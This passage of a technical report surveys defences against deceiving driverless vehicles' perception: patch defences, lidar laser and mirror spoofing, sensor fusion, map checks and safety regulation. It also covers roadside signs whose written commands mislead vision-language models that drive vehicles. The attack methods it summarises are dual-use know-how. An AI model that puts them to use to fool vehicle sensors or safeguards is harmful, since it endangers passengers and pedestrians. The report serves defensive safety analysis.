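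Small objects make this worse. On the ImageNet images, which are 224 pixels wide, the default masks for a 2% patch are 64 pixels wide. If a person 10 pixels tall wears a patch, any mask that covers the patch will almost certainly cover the person too, removing the evidence that someone is there. A main-line train would need a guarantee for these distant people. A guarantee is more promising for a door camera, where people fill much of the image.

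Researchers have adapted masking to detectors. ObjectSeeker, for example, divides the image along horizontal and vertical lines and runs the detector on parts of it, so that some parts don't contain the patch. Zheng and colleagues compared ObjectSeeker and an earlier certified method, DetectorGuard, with other defences under one hiding attack. The table shows the YOLOv3 detector's average precision for people.

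| Defence | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 29.8 |
| DetectorGuard (certified) | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| ObjectSeeker (certified) | 69.2 | 68.9 |
| PAD | 86.6 | 80.2 |
| NutNet | 87.4 | 84.0 |

The certified methods scored lower here, but this test measures only precision against one known attack. It doesn't measure their main advantage, which is that they can guarantee to find some of the people in view under every attack within their limits. NutNet scored higher but offers no such guarantee. The computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches it must allow for.

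Another 2025 method, *PatchDEMUX*, extends double masking to images with several labels, such as "person" and "train". Such images are closer to real street scenes, but the labels apply to the whole image and do not show where the person is. A train using this method would give the same label to a person on the platform and a person on the rails.

### Keeping signs from giving orders

Vehicles that use a vision-language model to choose actions also need protection against written commands. Telling the model to ignore text on objects is the simplest measure, but it relies on the same model that mistakes signs for instructions.

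A stricter design keeps most text away from the model. One program would find all the writing in the image and blank it out. Another would recognise official signs from a fixed list and pass on only a code, such as "road closed". An advertisement reading "turn right" would never reach the model as words. This design suits railways better than streets because railways use a fixed set of signs.

The CHAI tests suggest that even a perfect filter of this kind could only bring errors back down to the rates measured without a malicious sign. Those rates were about 4% for GPT-4o in the robot-car tests but a third for InternVL on new street photographs.

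A filter that blanks out text can also fail against an adaptive attacker, who would look for lettering that the filter misses but the model can still read. The filter would have to find writing in any language or colour. It could remove useful information too, such as the word "ambulance" on a vehicle.

### One hundred false alarms a day

Even a detector that catches every attack can be useless if it also reacts to harmless scenes. Suppose a small fleet of driverless buses makes 100,000 recognitions a day, and the attack detector raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them. That gives

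100,000 × 0.001 = 100 needless alarms a day,

or 36,500 a year. If there is perhaps one real attack a year, only about one alarm in 36,500 is real.

To cut needless alarms to one a month, the fleet would need a false-alarm rate of about one in three million. To be 95% confident of achieving that rate, the operator would need about nine million harmless recognitions without an alarm, by the same rule of thumb as for crashes. The fleet would take three months to collect them, or longer if many came from nearly identical images.

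The detector built by Sahu and colleagues raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17%, or 170 false alarms a day for this fleet. The samples also came from a single simulated route.

Waiting for several alarms in a row filters out fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent, because a strange shadow that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next. With independent errors, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in a billion sequences. If each false alarm instead has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the fleet still gets about 25 triple alarms a day. At ten images a second, waiting for the third alarm also delays the reaction by 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres.

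Small losses of accuracy also add up. PatchCleanser lowered ordinary accuracy on the ten-class images by only 0.2 percentage points. If a sign reader making 100,000 recognitions a day lost as much, it would make 200 more errors a day, even without an attack.

The effect of the alarms depends on how the vehicle responds to them. A hundred emergency stops a day would eventually injure standing passengers, but if the vehicle instead sent a short recording to a control room each time, one person could review all hundred in less than two hours, at a minute each. A middle option is for a bus to slow down gently while it collects more images, which does little harm if the alarm is false and shortens the stopping distance if it is real.

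Xiang and colleagues point out that some certified methods only detect a patch and don't recover the right answer, so an attacker can trigger the alarm repeatedly. One such method, Minority Reports, could guarantee detection for up to 74.3% of ImageNet images, a larger share than PatchCleanser could guarantee to classify correctly. Detection alone may be enough for a train that can wait safely at a platform. But if a robotaxi stops at every alarm, anyone could stop it by showing its camera a patch.

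## Can other sensors, maps and independent controls catch what the camera gets wrong?

A camera's error need not cause a crash if something else can stop the vehicle. This could be a second kind of sensor, a map, a separate brake or a person in a control room, but only if it still works when the camera fails.

### When two sensors fail together

Suppose an attack deceives a robotaxi's camera half the time, and the vehicle's lidar misses 1% of obstacles. The chance that both miss an obstacle is

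P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera has missed).

Suppose an attack deceives the camera half the time, and the lidar misses 1% of obstacles. If the two fail independently, the chance that both miss the obstacle is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%. But if the object that deceives the camera also defeats the lidar in 40% of those cases, the chance is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, which is forty times as high. The lidar would still miss only 1% of obstacles in everyday use, because attacks are rare. The operator can discover the 40% failure rate only by testing the lidar on objects that have already deceived the camera.

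The results also depend on how the robotaxi combines the sensors. If it brakes whenever either sensor detects something, it misses only the 0.5% of obstacles that both miss (assuming their misses are independent), but an attacker can stop it by making either one detect a false object. If it brakes only when both detect something, the attacker has to fool both, but the robotaxi now misses 50.5% of real obstacles. A compromise is to add a radar and brake when at least two of the three sensors detect something. If the radar independently misses 5% of obstacles, the robotaxi misses 3%, and a false object in one sensor alone does not stop it.

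Real systems seldom use such a simple vote. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) distinguish late fusion, in which each sensor has its own detector and the software matches the resulting boxes, from early fusion, which combines the data before any detector runs. They warn that the software that reconciles the sensors can itself become a point of failure. They reviewed 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles, and only a few tested fusion.

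Evidence suggests that sensor fusion helps against simple attacks. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect on vehicles with several sensors, and concluded that the lidar was the critical component to protect. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that basic lidar spoofing could not disrupt camera-lidar fusion.

On railways, fusion can also extend the range of detection. *Obstacle Detection using Camera and LiDAR for Train Forward Surveillance* (Kageyama, 2024) describes a test with a camera and nine lidars on a parked truck. The system detected a person 400 metres away in more than 90% of cases. That distance is enough for a train braking at 0.9 m/s² to stop from about 95 km/h. When the lidar finds a cluster of points above the track, the software raises the camera's score for an object there to the maximum, so a pattern that only lowers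 the camera's score for a person would not hide them.

However, the lidar in this design still depends on the camera. A neural network finds the rails in the camera image, and the software looks for lidar points only in a strip around them. An attack that shifted this strip sideways could make both sensors miss the same person, but the tests did not include an attack. At night, the camera detects little at long range, so the train relies on the lidar. Kageyama found no significant difference between day and night in the number of obstacle incidents on Japanese railways, so this reliance on the lidar is part of ordinary operation.

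### Lidar has its own weaknesses

A lidar sends out pulses of infrared light and times the echoes. An echo that returns after 100 nanoseconds comes from an object 15 metres away. A printed pattern that confuses a camera's neural network does not change this timing, but an attacker can interfere with the echoes in other ways.

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, used a laser to hide obstacles from a lidar by creating false echoes that seemed to come from right next to the sensor. The sensor kept these strong echoes instead of the real ones, and the software then discarded the false echoes for being too close, so nothing remained in that direction. Detection by three camera-lidar fusion systems fell by between 43% and 76%, although the attack did not touch the camera. In tests with a car moving at 5 km/h, the researchers removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a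 success rate of 92.7%.

They also proposed a defence that checks the direction of the echoes. It detected every attack in their recordings and raised a false alarm on 0.02% of normal ones. At ten scans a second, that would still mean about one false alarm every eight minutes.

By 2025, the attack worked at normal road speeds. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed lasers from the roadside at a lidar on an approaching car, starting from about 110 metres away, to try to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The table shows the results at 60 km/h for two lidars, each with its own detector. The second lidar sends coded pulses so it can recognise its own echoes.

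| Distance to the pedestrian | Attack success, first lidar | Attack success, second lidar | Second lidar's detection rate with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 72% | 50% |

Between 20 and 30 metres, the second lidar's detector found the pedestrian only about half the time even without the attack, so the attack may have made little difference there. At 60 to 70 metres, the detector found the pedestrian every time without the attack and never with it.

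A car needs about 20 metres of braking to stop from 60 km/h, so the attack has to last until the car is close. An attack that works only at long range may be enough against a tram, though nobody tested this. A tram at that speed needs about 64 metres to stop, including half a second's delay, so if it first detects a person at 50 metres, it hits them at about 30 km/h.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving program. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack, in a test limited to 5 km/h, it failed to detect the car and drove into it. The vehicle used lidar to detect obstacles, so the test does not show whether a working camera would have prevented the collision.

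Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which stops attacks that must be synchronised with those pulses. Coded pulses also make it harder for an attacker to hide real objects from the lidar. But manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another. Sato and colleagues point out that more complex codes would need more laser light, which could harm people's eyes.

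Codes do not help against a mirror, because the returning light is the lidar's own. If a pulse travels 12 metres to a roadside mirror and another 10 metres to a parked car, the lidar registers a car 22 metres away, behind the mirror. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments by Yahia and others in which such a phantom made a real vehicle brake. The materials cost tens of dollars. A camera facing the same mirror might also record the reflected car, so it could confirm the phantom instead of exposing it.

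MirrorGuard looks for physical signs that an object in the lidar data is a reflection. Such a phantom always appears behind the mirror, where an opaque board would block any direct view. It is also dimmer than the real object because the light bounces off the mirror twice. With a mirror that reflects 80% of the light, the lidar receives only 64% of what it otherwise would. On recordings of the attack, the program removed 96.31% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of the other points. Its design does not cover curved or moving mirrors, or mirrors that hide a real object.

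Mirror-like sheets can also mislead a lidar by creating false "shadows" in its data. An object normally leaves a gap in the data behind it, so a false one can lead a detector to report an object that isn't there. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues tested this attack at distances of 1 to 14 metres, and their own check on the detector's bounding boxes stopped it in every test. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used electromagnetic interference to change a lidar's output. Such interference can also corrupt camera images, so the two sensors may be less independent than their different physics suggests.

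An attacker who can touch the vehicle can tamper with its sensors directly. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, describes an attack that uses a particular kind of tape placed over a lidar or camera. Researchers from Munich presented it in August 2026 as *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*. Laskov gives no success rates, but the work shows that one simple method can affect both kinds of sensor.

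Tape on a sensor, like the scratches in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, moves with the vehicle, so it causes errors on one bus in many places. A patch on a sign affects many buses at the same place. An operator can therefore tell the two apart by comparing errors across its fleet, and can deal with tape by inspecting the sensors regularly.

### A false object on which both sensors agree

An attacker can defeat fusion more directly by making the sensors produce consistent false data. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly. A box in the image therefore corresponds to a long, widening region of space, called a frustum, and the object could be almost anywhere along it. In Hallyburton and colleagues' frustum attack, the attacker places false lidar points inside a real object's frustum. The camera and lidar then both detect an object there, but the fused distance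 is wrong.

Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the attack worked on all six kinds of system tested, three of which combined a camera with lidar. It also got past three defences designed to detect false lidar points. Comparing an object's height in the image with its lidar distance might still expose the attack. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall appears about 38 pixels tall at 40 metres and 75 pixels tall at 20 metres. If the lidar points are at 20 metres but the car in the image is only 38 pixels tall, one of the measurements must be wrong. This check requires a reasonable estimate of the object's true height.

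An attacker can also fake the object in both sensors. Khan and colleagues did this, only in simulation, with an infrared projection that deceived the camera and laser pulses that deceived the lidar. Placing both at the same point produced a phantom with a high score. On a road, the attacker would have to keep two beams aligned on a moving vehicle. A physical object avoids this difficulty, and Khan and colleagues cite work by Zhu and others in which one object affected camera, lidar and radar together. The sensors' failures are then not independent, as in the 20% case in the opening example.

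### Is the signal where the map shows it?

A stored map allows a different kind of check. Its basic logic has four cases.

| | Camera reports a signal or sign | Camera reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Map shows one here** | Accept it if the position matches | Slow down or stop, because something may be hiding it |
| **Map shows none here** | Doubt it | Carry on |

Checking the camera against other sensors and maps catches many attacks that hide real objects or create false ones. Attacks that change how the camera reads a sign or signal are harder to catch. A map can store the number on a permanent speed-limit sign, so software can reject the camera's reading if it mistakes a 50 for an 80. The colour of a traffic light or railway signal changes, so the map stores only its position and can't reveal that the camera has read a red light as green.

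Map checks suit railways because the equipment beside the line seldom moves. Mahtani, Chouchani and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Autonomous Train Safety Through A Priori-Map Based Perception*, describe this approach for a French prototype of a GoA4 passenger train. They combined a map with lidar data to classify the track and the equipment around it, and argued that agreement between the two could increase confidence in the neural network's output. They did not test the approach against deception.

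Roadworks show the limits of checking signs against a map. Suppose a driverless bus has a mapped limit of 50 km/h and meets a temporary sign for 30 km/h. If it trusts the map, it drives past the workers too fast. Obeying whichever limit is lower is safer, but an attacker could still slow or stop the bus with a fake sign.

The bus does not always have a more cautious option. A temporary arrow may direct it into the opposite lane, which is dangerous if the arrow is false, but ignoring the arrow may also be dangerous if it is real. An operator can enter planned roadworks in the map beforehand, but if the police closed a road five minutes ago, the bus has to stop and ask a person.

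A map check also fails if the vehicle miscalculates its own position. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) describes how attackers could cover landmarks with cloth that absorbs the lidar's light, so that the software can no longer match them to the map. *MirrorDrift* (2026) uses moving mirrors to make the estimated position drift. In *WIP* (2025), Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues investigate why a common method of matching lidar scans to a map is vulnerable. An error of four metres could be enough to assign a train the signal for the adjacent track. Trains can reduce this risk by measuring their position with beacons between the rails and by counting wheel turns, neither of which depends on lidar.

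### The network proposes and a simple program checks

Certified control is a design in which a neural network must supply evidence for its answer, and a small, separate program checks that evidence. Only the small program has to be verified, so the network can be as complicated as its builders like. Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, tried this with three German signs used in shunting, the movement of trains and wagons around a yard. One means stop and the other two permit movement. All three show two similar half-circles and differ mainly in the angle of the shapes.

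The check works as follows:

1. A YOLOv8 detector finds a sign and passes on the image, the box and the class it has chosen. Together these are called the certificate.
2. The monitor, which contains no neural network, traces the outlines of the shapes inside the box.
3. It looks for two separate shapes of similar size and with similar angles.
4. It compares their angle with the one expected for the chosen class, which is 0, 45 or 90 degrees, and allows an error of 18 degrees.
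5. It rejects the certificate if any of these conditions fails.

The allowed angles do not overlap, so a stop sign would have to appear tilted by at least 27 degrees to pass for the nearest of the other two.

Roßbach and Leuschel tested three sizes of detector on 28,283 images containing 43,638 signs.

| Detector | False detections without monitor | False detections with monitor | Recall without monitor | Recall with monitor |
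|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 58% | 50% |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 61% | 52% |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 52% | 47% |

The monitor removed almost every false detection and took only 0.7 milliseconds per check, but it also rejected 10% to 15% of correct detections. Rejecting a sign that permits movement causes delay, but rejecting a stop sign is dangerous if the train carries on when it detects nothing. The design therefore needs a rule that the train may move only after it has recognised permission to do so.

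The detectors missed about half the signs, and the monitor can do nothing about a sign that the detector never reports. The researchers made the test images by distorting a few pictures of signs and pasting them onto views from train cabs. They did not address which sign applied to which track, and they had not yet proved that the monitor's code follows its specification.

They did not test an attack either. A sticker that confuses a neural network might not change the outlines, in which case the monitor would reject the false answer. But both programs use the same camera image, so infrared light or a well-made counterfeit sign could fool both. The method also needs an object with a simple, fixed shape, which people on a track do not have.

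### Controls that act when recognition fails

Some safeguards do not try to correct the camera. They limit what the vehicle can do if the camera is wrong.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Train protection system | Excess speed, and movement beyond the train's authority | People and objects on the track |
| Automatic emergency brake | An obstacle close ahead | Most steering errors, red lights, and obstacles its own sensor misses |
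| Speed tied to sight distance | Late recognition | An obstacle that stays hidden |
| Fences and platform doors | Most people, before they reach the track | Anything that gets in at a crossing or falls from a bridge |
| Remote staff | Strange scenes that can wait for an answer | Anything that needs action within seconds |

Train protection is the strongest of these safeguards against a misread signal. If a train receives its movement authority over a data link, a camera that reads a red signal as green does not extend that authority, and the brakes still come on. Simpler equipment brakes the train only after it has passed the red signal. Braking at 0.9 m/s², the train then needs 69 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 274 metres from 80 km/h, so it stops in time only if the danger is farther away than that. On a line without train protection, no technical system checks the camera's reading.

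The best evidence on emergency brakes comes from Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. They tested OpenPilot in a simulator, with the car approaching slower traffic at 80 km/h. They entered errors of the size that patches had caused in earlier studies, rather than showing patches to the simulated camera. One attack falsified the distance to the car ahead, another the steering, and a third both. Without safeguards, every attacked run ended in an accident.

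The table shows the share of accidents that each safeguard prevented.

| Safeguard | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake using the deceived camera data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency brake using independent data | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver alone, reacting after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver, limits on commands and independent brake | 100% | 53% | 52% |

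In the first two rows, the same brake prevented every accident caused by a false distance when it had independent data, but only about one in five when it shared the camera's error. It was much less useful against false steering, because a car can leave its lane with nothing in front of it.

The last row shows that safeguards can also interfere with each other. When both distance and steering were false, a driver acting alone did better than the same driver with an independent brake, because the brake had priority and sometimes overrode the driver's better response.

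A more complicated safeguard, a neural network trained to take over the controls, was not better. It prevented nearly all the forward collisions in the false-distance runs, but in 66% of those runs the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it, even though the network received correct sensor data.

All of these results come from simulations using software made for cars with a driver. Only the rows without a driver apply to a driverless bus or robotaxi, and in those rows more than half of the steering accidents still happened. Trams and trains have no steering to attack, so an independent brake could cover a larger share of their risk. But a tram would have to start braking much earlier than a car, so the brake's sensor would need a longer range.

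Speed limits tied to sight distance build that requirement into the driving. If the sensors can reliably detect a person at distance D, the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop in time is

v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at,

where a is the braking rate and t the delay before braking. With half a second's delay, and the braking rates used earlier, this gives the following speeds.

| Reliable detection distance | Main-line train | Street tram | Robotaxi |
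|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 20 km/h | 32 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 40 m | 29 km/h | 47 km/h | 74 km/h |
| 60 m | 36 km/h | 58 km/h | 92 km/h |

A limit like this protects against fog and darkness, and against attacks that fail as the vehicle gets closer. In Pavlitska and colleagues' test, the car sometimes recognised the red light again within seven metres. If it had always done so, a car travelling at up to 25 km/h could have stopped. But the limit gives no protection if the attack lasts until impact. The software must also base the limit on the distance at which the sensors actually work, and an attack can shorten that distance without changing the software's estimate of it. Main-line trains could not keep to most timetables if they had to drive slowly enough to stop within 60 metres, which is one reason fences and train protection matter more for them.

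Remote staff can apply human judgement, but they often rely on the same cameras as the vehicle. They will probably recognise a stop sign despite a sticker designed to fool the software, but a life-size photograph of a pedestrian, or an image altered by infrared light, may deceive them as it deceived the vehicle. They are also too slow to prevent most collisions. If they take 2.5 seconds to react and the data link adds half a second, a robotaxi at 50 km/h travels 42 metres before it receives the command. They are mainly useful for deciding what a vehicle should do once it has stopped.

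### When stopping is the wrong answer

Most of these safeguards eventually stop the vehicle, on the assumption that a stationary vehicle is safe. This is usually true on a metro, where the only harm is typically a delay. But if a tunnel has smoke in it, stopping can trap passengers where evacuation is hardest, and continuing to the next station may be safer.

Stopping on a level crossing creates a different danger. A train or tram that stops across the road blocks traffic, perhaps including an ambulance, and a driverless bus that stops on the rails may be hit by a train. A 12-metre bus crossing 10 metres of railway at 20 km/h needs about four seconds to get clear. It should wait until there is room on the far side before it enters, and should not stop on the rails because of an alarm from a single sensor. To follow this rule, the bus needs a reliable measurement of its position. The rule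 also gives an attacker a short stretch where the bus ignores some alarms. The bus must still stop for an obstacle that several sensors confirm.

An attacker may also want the vehicle to stop. When Sato and colleagues made their test vehicle's lidar detect a wall that wasn't there, the vehicle stopped for as long as the attack lasted. In Bouferroum and colleagues' simulations, a vehicle stopped for a false obstacle created by a mirror, and the car behind crashed into it. An extra sensor makes this attack easier if the vehicle stops whenever any one sensor detects an obstacle.

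Many stopped vehicles can overwhelm the people assigned to help them. If a false sign halts 20 robotaxis and two remote staff need three minutes for each, the last one waits half an hour.

Vehicles can instead respond in stages. *What Would Trojans Do?* proposes a monitor that uses disagreements between sensors to estimate whether one is under attack. When the sensors disagree about a distant object, a bus could slow down gently, as it could for a doubtful attack alarm, and stop fully only for an obstacle that is close or confirmed. Braking at an ordinary emergency rate of 3 m/s², it needs less than 6 metres to stop from 20 km/h, compared with 32 metres from 50 km/h. If the disagreement continues, the bus can pull in at the next safe place and wait for a person to decide what to do.

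## What must an operator prove before such a service may run?

Before a driverless service carries passengers, a public authority must accept that it is safe enough. For buses and taxis, the manufacturer usually seeks approval for the type of vehicle, and the operator then needs permission to run it in a particular place. For trains, the authorities approve the vehicle, and the operator must show that it can run the train safely on its lines. Much of the evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by analysis and test results, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The rules cover faults and ordinary failures in detail but are much vaguer about deliberate attempts to deceive the camera.

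### Who is responsible for a sticker?

Engineers divide the causes of harm into three fields. Functional safety deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Safety of the intended functionality deals with equipment that works as designed but is not good enough, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. Cybersecurity deals with attackers.

A sticker that makes a driverless bus read a stop sign as a speed limit fits none of these neatly.

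| Field and main road standard | Reason to cover the sticker | Reason to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Functional safety (ISO 26262) | A wrong output can cause a crash | Every component works as designed |
| Safety of the intended functionality (ISO 21448) | The network's weakness is a limit on its performance | Someone exploited it on purpose |
| Cybersecurity (ISO/SAE 21434) | The act is deliberate | The attacker broke into no computer |

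Each team may assume that another is responsible for the sticker. The engineers who analyse performance limits can class it as an attack, since ISO 21448 leaves attacks on a vehicle's security to other standards, and the security team can reply that nobody touched the vehicle. But graffiti might cause the same error by accident, so the weakness is not purely a security matter. Yan and Yin discuss adversarial inputs under both performance limits and security.

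A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), covers AI in road vehicles. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) says the specification deals with harm from an AI component's inadequate outputs, which could include the misread sign, as well as harm from faults. However, *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) notes that the specification describes how to build a safety argument without setting the safety requirements the AI must meet. A manufacturer could therefore follow it without reaching any fixed level of resistance to attack.

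### Railway standards and learned software

European railways manage safety through a family of standards. EN 50126 covers the process over a system's whole life, EN 50129 the safety case, and EN 50716 (2023) software. Zeller and Schnitzer report that EN 50126 does not yet address machine learning, and that EN 50716 describes its difficulties only in general terms, in an annex. Thomas and Conrad find no guidance there on when a railway may use AI or how to certify it.

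The usual software checks do not work well on a neural network. Engineers normally trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, then run tests until they have exercised all the code. A network's behaviour comes mostly from numbers set in training, and no engineer can point to the ones that fulfil a requirement such as "detect a person lying across the rails". The code around those numbers is so simple that processing a single arbitrary image can exercise most of it, so high coverage is almost no evidence that the network works correctly.

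Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operating conditions into many small sets, such as a curve in fog at dusk, and testing the network on each one. They expect this to give a single network only a low level of assurance. The rest would have to come from the design of the whole system, for example a second detector of a different type, a map, or a simple program that checks the network's output, as in certified control.

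A railway also needs to know how good is good enough. EU law offers three ways to decide, and Thomas and Conrad show how each applies to obstacle detection:

- The railway can follow accepted rules, but no complete set exists for safety-critical learned software.
- It can compare its system with a similar one already in use. Driverless metros run in a protected environment, so little of their record carries over. A human driver is a possible yardstick, but one study they cite found that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility.
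- It can estimate the risk directly. One such analysis arrived at safety integrity levels from 1 to, exceptionally, 3, on a scale where 4 is the strictest. safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains, settled on a 1% chance of failure each time the function is needed.

An average target like that 1% can conceal a complete failure under attack. If a detector misses 1% of people on the track in ordinary use, and one encounter in 10,000 involves a pattern that always hides the person, the average failure rate rises only from 1% to 1.01%. An operator therefore needs a separate target for attacks that counts only encounters in which someone is attacking.

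### The argument that nobody will attack

safe.trAIn is the most detailed attempt so far to write a safety argument for learned perception on a main-line train. According to DIN's *safe train*, the project developed a GoA4 system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, used the project to start two specifications, one for terminology and one for describing the conditions in which a train may operate.

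The project's method begins with a list of things that can go wrong with AI, such as wrongly labelled training images or poor performance in bad weather. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, show how it works for a network that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track. The team breaks each concern into goals for this particular train, turns each goal into a requirement that the network either meets or fails, and collects the evidence during development. For natural disturbances, the requirement is that

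score on images with condition i ≥ threshold for condition i, for every i on the list.

The listed conditions are sensor noise, poor light, dust, droplets or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric distortions.

Schnitzer and colleagues also considered attacks, both changes to individual pixels and deceptive patterns in the scene. They left attacks out because the project's risk analysis rated their likelihood as "negligibly small" and because researchers still disagree about whether testing and hardening a network against them is worthwhile. Instead of a test, their scheme requires a written argument that resistance to attack is unnecessary, approved by a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways.

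For a regional train, the first reason is defensible today. The experiments on railway images altered the image files, and a small printed pattern loses its effect at the distances a train's cameras must cover. But trains stay in service for decades, and a single published pattern that works could make an attack more likely within weeks. An operator's written argument would be more convincing if it listed the attackers the operator had considered and the events that would reopen the question.

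The second reason is weaker. Even if retraining the network didn't help, a test would tell the operator whether it needed a second sensor.

The choice of reviewers also matters. In 2021, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published advice for road vehicles, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues. It recommends that specialists in vehicles, machine learning and cybersecurity design such systems together. The approving team in the train example does not have to include a security specialist, although its main task here is to judge what an attacker might do.

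Schnitzer and colleagues present their example as an illustration and do not claim that its evidence would be sufficient. The wider project also left several ordinary problems open. Zeller and Schnitzer list 22 concerns, and for four of them the project could not demonstrate a solution:

- differences between synthetic and real images
- unreliable answers in rare situations
- uncertainty in the network's answers
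- changes in the operating data over time

This supports the view that main-line trains have a more urgent problem than attacks. A railway that can't yet show how its detector handles rare scenes with no attack has to do so before it turns to attacks.

Railway cybersecurity has its own specification, CLC/TS 50701, which the International Electrotechnical Commission has been developing into a worldwide standard, IEC 63452. The specification groups equipment into zones and the connections between them into conduits, then sets the protection each one needs. This suits a signalling network, but a poster beside the line belongs to no zone, and light entering a lens is not an obvious conduit. An assessor would have to choose to treat the lens as an input that an attacker can reach.

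### Rules for driverless buses and taxis

The main cybersecurity law for road vehicles is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It is in force in the EU, and many countries outside Europe also use rules written by UNECE's vehicle forum. Manufacturers must run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each type of vehicle and test their protective measures before approval. An annex's example threats include manipulating the information a sensor collects, for instance by holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor. A manufacturer therefore can't treat physical deception as outside cybersecurity. But the magnet acts on the vehicle itself, and it is less clear that the same entry covers a roadside sign.

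Driverless vehicles in the EU also need approval under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets procedures and technical specifications for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

A worldwide counterpart is close to taking effect. The UN vehicle forum voted for rules on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) also described the rules as adopted, but they were not yet legally binding. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force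 around 30 January 2027.

The regulation covers cars, buses and goods vehicles, so it applies to robotaxis and driverless buses but not to trams. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the forum's session reports, in which a co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass marks. An approval authority that worries about stickers can therefore question the safety case, but has no standard sticker test to apply.

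Monitoring may do more against deception than the initial approval does. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft of the parallel global technical regulation. It would require manufacturers to monitor their systems in use, investigate safety-related events, report them to the authorities and revise their list of hazards based on what they learn. These duties would probably apply if a bus drove past a stop sign, whatever the cause.

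Reporting such an attack as a cybersecurity problem may be harder. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which manufacturers would report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit. When a sticker causes a bus to misread a camera image, the control unit is still running its software correctly, so a manufacturer might conclude that there was no such threat. The event could then appear in the statistics as an ordinary recognition error.

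The two UN texts have different legal effects. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one falls under a 1958 agreement and the other under a 1998 agreement. The United States belongs only to the 1998 agreement, which does not oblige it to adopt the rules at home. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, asked for public comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). It wanted the comments to inform the government's position and any future American rules.

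American manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal standards and do not need federal approval before they sell it. NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. Permission to run a driverless service comes mainly from the states. In California, a company needs one permit for the vehicles and another, from a different agency, to carry passengers.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It also creates permits for automated passenger services. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. A careful driver would stop at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so the comparison gives regulators a reason to ask about such signs. But the Act would not necessarily exclude a vehicle that failed to stop at one, because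 the vehicle might still be safer than a human driver overall.

### The AI Act reaches vehicles indirectly

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, such as adversarial examples.

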